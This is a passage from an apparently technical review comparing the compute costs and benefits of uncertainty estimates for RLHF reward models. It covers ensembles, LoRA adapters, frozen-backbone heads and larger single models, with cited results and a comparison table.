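The heads trained for half as many steps as the single model, so the totals exaggerate the saving from freezing the backbone. Per step, the time fell from about 45 seconds to 12. That is close to what one would expect from leaving out the backward pass, and it suggests that the researchers still ran the backbone at every step. Stored embeddings would have reduced the 7 hours considerably. (The times don't convert neatly into a cost per pair. The paper gives a dataset of about 50,000 pairs, but 4,125 steps with 32 pairs each would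 cover 132,000.)

*RewardUQ* used one machine with four NVIDIA GH200 processors and 378 GB of graphics memory. It gives size limits for the four methods but not training times or latencies. The limit is 4 billion parameters for the LoRA adapters and dropout, and 32 billion for the two frozen-backbone methods. By the rough count above, eight passes through a 4-billion-parameter backbone take as much compute as one pass through a 32-billion-parameter one, so scoring with LoRA at its size limit takes about as much compute as scoring with the frozen-backbone methods at theirs.

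Papers claim efficiency more often than they measure latency. Xu and colleagues report times in seconds for their routing experiment, but the judge took up most of that time, so the figures give little indication of how long the uncertainty estimate takes.

### What the extra cost buys

Gleave and Irving tested the uncertainty estimates of full ensembles against a gold model. Going from 3 members to 42 raised the rank correlation between uncertainty and error from 0.25 to 0.36, but required 14 times as much training and scoring.

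Most of that gain probably comes early. If the whole rise comes from reduced sampling noise, the correlation would be roughly 0.29 with 5 members, 0.33 with 10 and 0.35 with 20. Ten members would then provide about three quarters of the improvement with less than a quarter of the resources that 42 need. With small heads, saving resources is hardly a reason to stop at ten, since going from 3 heads to 42 adds only 84 MB in the worked example. But adding heads reduces only the sampling noise, not the errors that all the heads share.

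*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports a benefit as well as costs. The researchers trained 80 GPT-2 policies with a drift penalty that grew with the variance between the ten heads, and 80 with an ordinary drift penalty. Both groups used the heads' average reward, and the researchers adjusted the penalties so that both moved about equally far from the starting model. According to a larger reward model, 29% of the ordinary policies ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. The average reward was almost the same, at 0.31 and 0.34.

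The variance estimate therefore made the outcome more consistent without clearly improving it on average, and it added only 7 hours (14%) to the reward model's training time. Training the 160 policies took about 618 hours, or 3.86 hours each, which was over ten times as long as training the reward model and its heads. Someone who trains only one policy may find the extra 7 hours worthwhile to lower the risk of a bad run. The ten heads were tested only with this very small policy. The risk also fell for larger policies, for example from 36% to 7% for Mistral-7B, but there the variance came from score ranges given by prompted language models, not from an ensemble.

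### One larger model for the same compute

The money for an ensemble could instead pay for one larger reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two options, although they did not set out to make one. Five of their smaller models together have slightly more weights than one model of the next size. The table gives the evaluator's average reward for policies trained with each option, using the mean of the ensemble and the best drift penalty.

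| Comparison | One larger model | Five smaller, same pretraining | Five smaller, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: 770 million vs 5 × 220 million | 1.51 | −0.39 | −0.34 |
| Summaries: 3 billion vs 5 × 770 million | 1.73 | 1.66 | 2.04 |
| Dialogue: 770 million vs 5 × 220 million | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Dialogue: 3 billion vs 5 × 770 million | 2.32 | 2.20 | 2.29 |

The larger model beat the ensemble in seven of the eight comparisons, even though the ensembles had 28% to 43% more weights. Several margins are small enough to be noise. The one ensemble that won needed five separate pretraining runs, which took far more compute than fine-tuning, so that comparison did not really use equal compute. Penalising disagreement within the ensembles would not have changed the winner in any comparison.

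Zhang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They compared ensembles of 3-billion-parameter models with the last-layer width of a 7-billion-parameter model, although this comparison favoured the larger model. They suggest that the small models gave worse uncertainty estimates because they had not learned the preferences well. Even an ensemble of five failed on TL;DR, despite having more than twice the larger model's weights in total.

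Starting from a better backbone can take even less compute. The Skywork backbones that raised accuracy in *RewardUQ* take no more compute to run than generic ones of the same size, while eight LoRA adapters take eight times as much. Skywork's earlier training was compute-intensive, using about 420 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains, but anyone who downloads the models avoids repeating it.

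This evidence doesn't settle whether a larger or better-initialised model would leave fewer confident errors than an ensemble with the same compute. Higher accuracy reduces the number of errors but doesn't flag the ones that remain. Last-layer methods and small heads, however, hardly require a smaller model. In the worked example, the matrix adds 67 MB to a 14 GB model, so someone can use the largest reward model they can run and still get an uncertainty estimate. Only full ensembles, LoRA ensembles and dropout that needs repeated passes have to find enough additional errors to justify using a smaller backbone.
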